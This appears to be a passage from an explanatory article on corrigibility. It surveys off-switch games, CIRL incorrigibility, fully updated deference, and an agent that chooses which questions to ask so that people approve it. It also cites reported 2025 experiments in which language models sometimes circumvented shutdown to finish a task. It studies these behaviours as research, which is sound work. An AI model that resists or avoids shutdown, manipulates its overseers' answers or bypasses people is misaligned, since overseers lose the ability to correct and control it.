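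Asking can become unreliable too, because a capable agent can predict the answers. The delivery robot might foresee that people will say yes to "may I use firm, level ground?" and no to "may I drive over someone's lawn?" If it can choose which question to ask, it can effectively choose its own reward and get a person to approve it. Armstrong suggests training the agent on questions labeled manipulative or honest, but accepts that this fails once the agent can also predict and steer the labels. At that point, people have nothing left to teach it, and it has to extend its goals by its own judgment, perhaps with extra conservatism.

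### What happens when the uncertainty runs out

Uncertainty about its goal also gives an agent a reason to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyze a robot with three options. It can act, it can announce the action and let a person switch it off, or it can switch itself off and score zero. If the action is worth *U* to the person, and she allows it only when *U* is positive, then

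value of announcing = E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

so announcing is never worse than either of the other options. At the garden gate, with the original odds, driving straight in averages 10.6 points. Announcing averages 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, because the company stops the robot if R2 is right. The gain of 2 points is the robot's incentive to keep its off switch working.

That incentive shrinks as the robot learns. If *q* is the probability of R2, the gain is 20*q*, so a robot that is sure of R1 gains nothing by announcing. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, that robot does better to bypass her. If she gives the wrong instruction one time in a hundred, the robot prefers to drive straight in once *q* falls below about 0.7%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think bypassing a person is sometimes right, as when a car is driving a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.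 *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. In the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to announce but lowered the value the robot produced, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also noted that the person is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

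Yudkowsky and others at MIRI developed this worry into the *problem of fully updated deference*, which Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains with a deliberately absurd example. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color but doesn't know what that color is. People hope this uncertainty will make it accept being switched off, but it can find out the color, and then it has no reason to defer. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist now.

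Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, replied that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its initial beliefs ruled out everything better. He also argued that "stay on and keep observing" is an action the AI should announce, unless that action is certain to be harmless. He added that if the AI's goal were close enough to the true one that people still got 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably be much better off than on their own. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when more evidence isn't worth collecting, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can currently write down to settle far from human values. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct.

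The robot that never considered hard surfaces has such a model. Once R1 is the only candidate left, maximin, minimax regret and CVaR all send it across the lawn, and it can explain a gardener's shouting only as a mistake. Russell's reply therefore depends on the initial list of candidates including one close to the true reward. The agents in the tests by Liampas and by Regan and Boutilier started with such a candidate, but this is hard to guarantee for a deployed robot.

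*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can remove a robot's incentive to defer to a person. In its example, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 points, depending on a fact that only the person knows, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person says. Half of those cases result in −50, which is an average loss of 2.5 points across all cases, when the most anyone can gain is 2. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the robot has no reason to obey it.

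Hard-coding the robot to obey the command raises the average back above zero, to 0.9. But the robot then avoids situations in which it would receive the command, if it can. Compensating it for the reward it loses by shutting down prevents this if avoiding the command carries a slight penalty, but not if it brings a slight gain. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so that it works even if the rest of the system has serious errors. The robot would also need an incentive to keep the module.

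He also describes a limit on robots that check their own understanding. Suppose a robot follows orders for a while, then acts on its own judgment if it has predicted the orders accurately. If it treats a good action and a bad one as the same, its predictions are perfect, but it then always takes the bad one. Bobu and colleagues' test could fail for the same reason.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, found that a robot can fail to defer to a person even when its model is correct. In their example, a game lasts 100 rounds, and one action is worth −1 and another is worth 1. The robot proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut down. It stays on because it has 99 rounds left to learn about the other action. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this. When feedback carries a penalty, the robot also acts without asking if it is fairly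 sure. Freedman and Gleave don't think this is always bad, because an assistant that asked before picking up each mug would be useless. Their robots usually paused or did something cautious instead of carrying out a plan the person had rejected. Gleave thinks that asking only when uncertain is desirable if the robot's uncertainty is well calibrated, which brings back the problem of the initial list.

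How much an AI should defer also depends on what it and the person each know. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the example of an AI that deletes files for a person. Only she knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the AI knows which version its code suits. If the AI always asks, the average payoff is 1. If it runs the older type of code without asking and asks only about the newer type, the payoff is 1.75. They prove that an AI that observes everything the person observes never needs to defer to her. Giving her more information can make an optimal AI defer less.

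Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI may not value learning, and may not be certain to learn what people want. The first point applies to a maximin robot, which gains nothing at the garden gate by announcing instead of switching itself off.

Evidence suggests that people can't take deference for granted. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. These models lacked the explicit uncertainty that the theory assumes, so the experiments don't test the theory.

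Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions strict priority over the task, so that no amount of reward from deliveries can outweigh one. This doesn't depend on the robot being uncertain, so it could still work after the robot had settled on the wrong candidate. They warn that such a priority is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences, because whether people want the robot to shut down depends on what they have just told it. The priority would make the delivery robot stop on the lawn when someone told it to, but wouldn't prevent it from driving onto the lawn in the first place.
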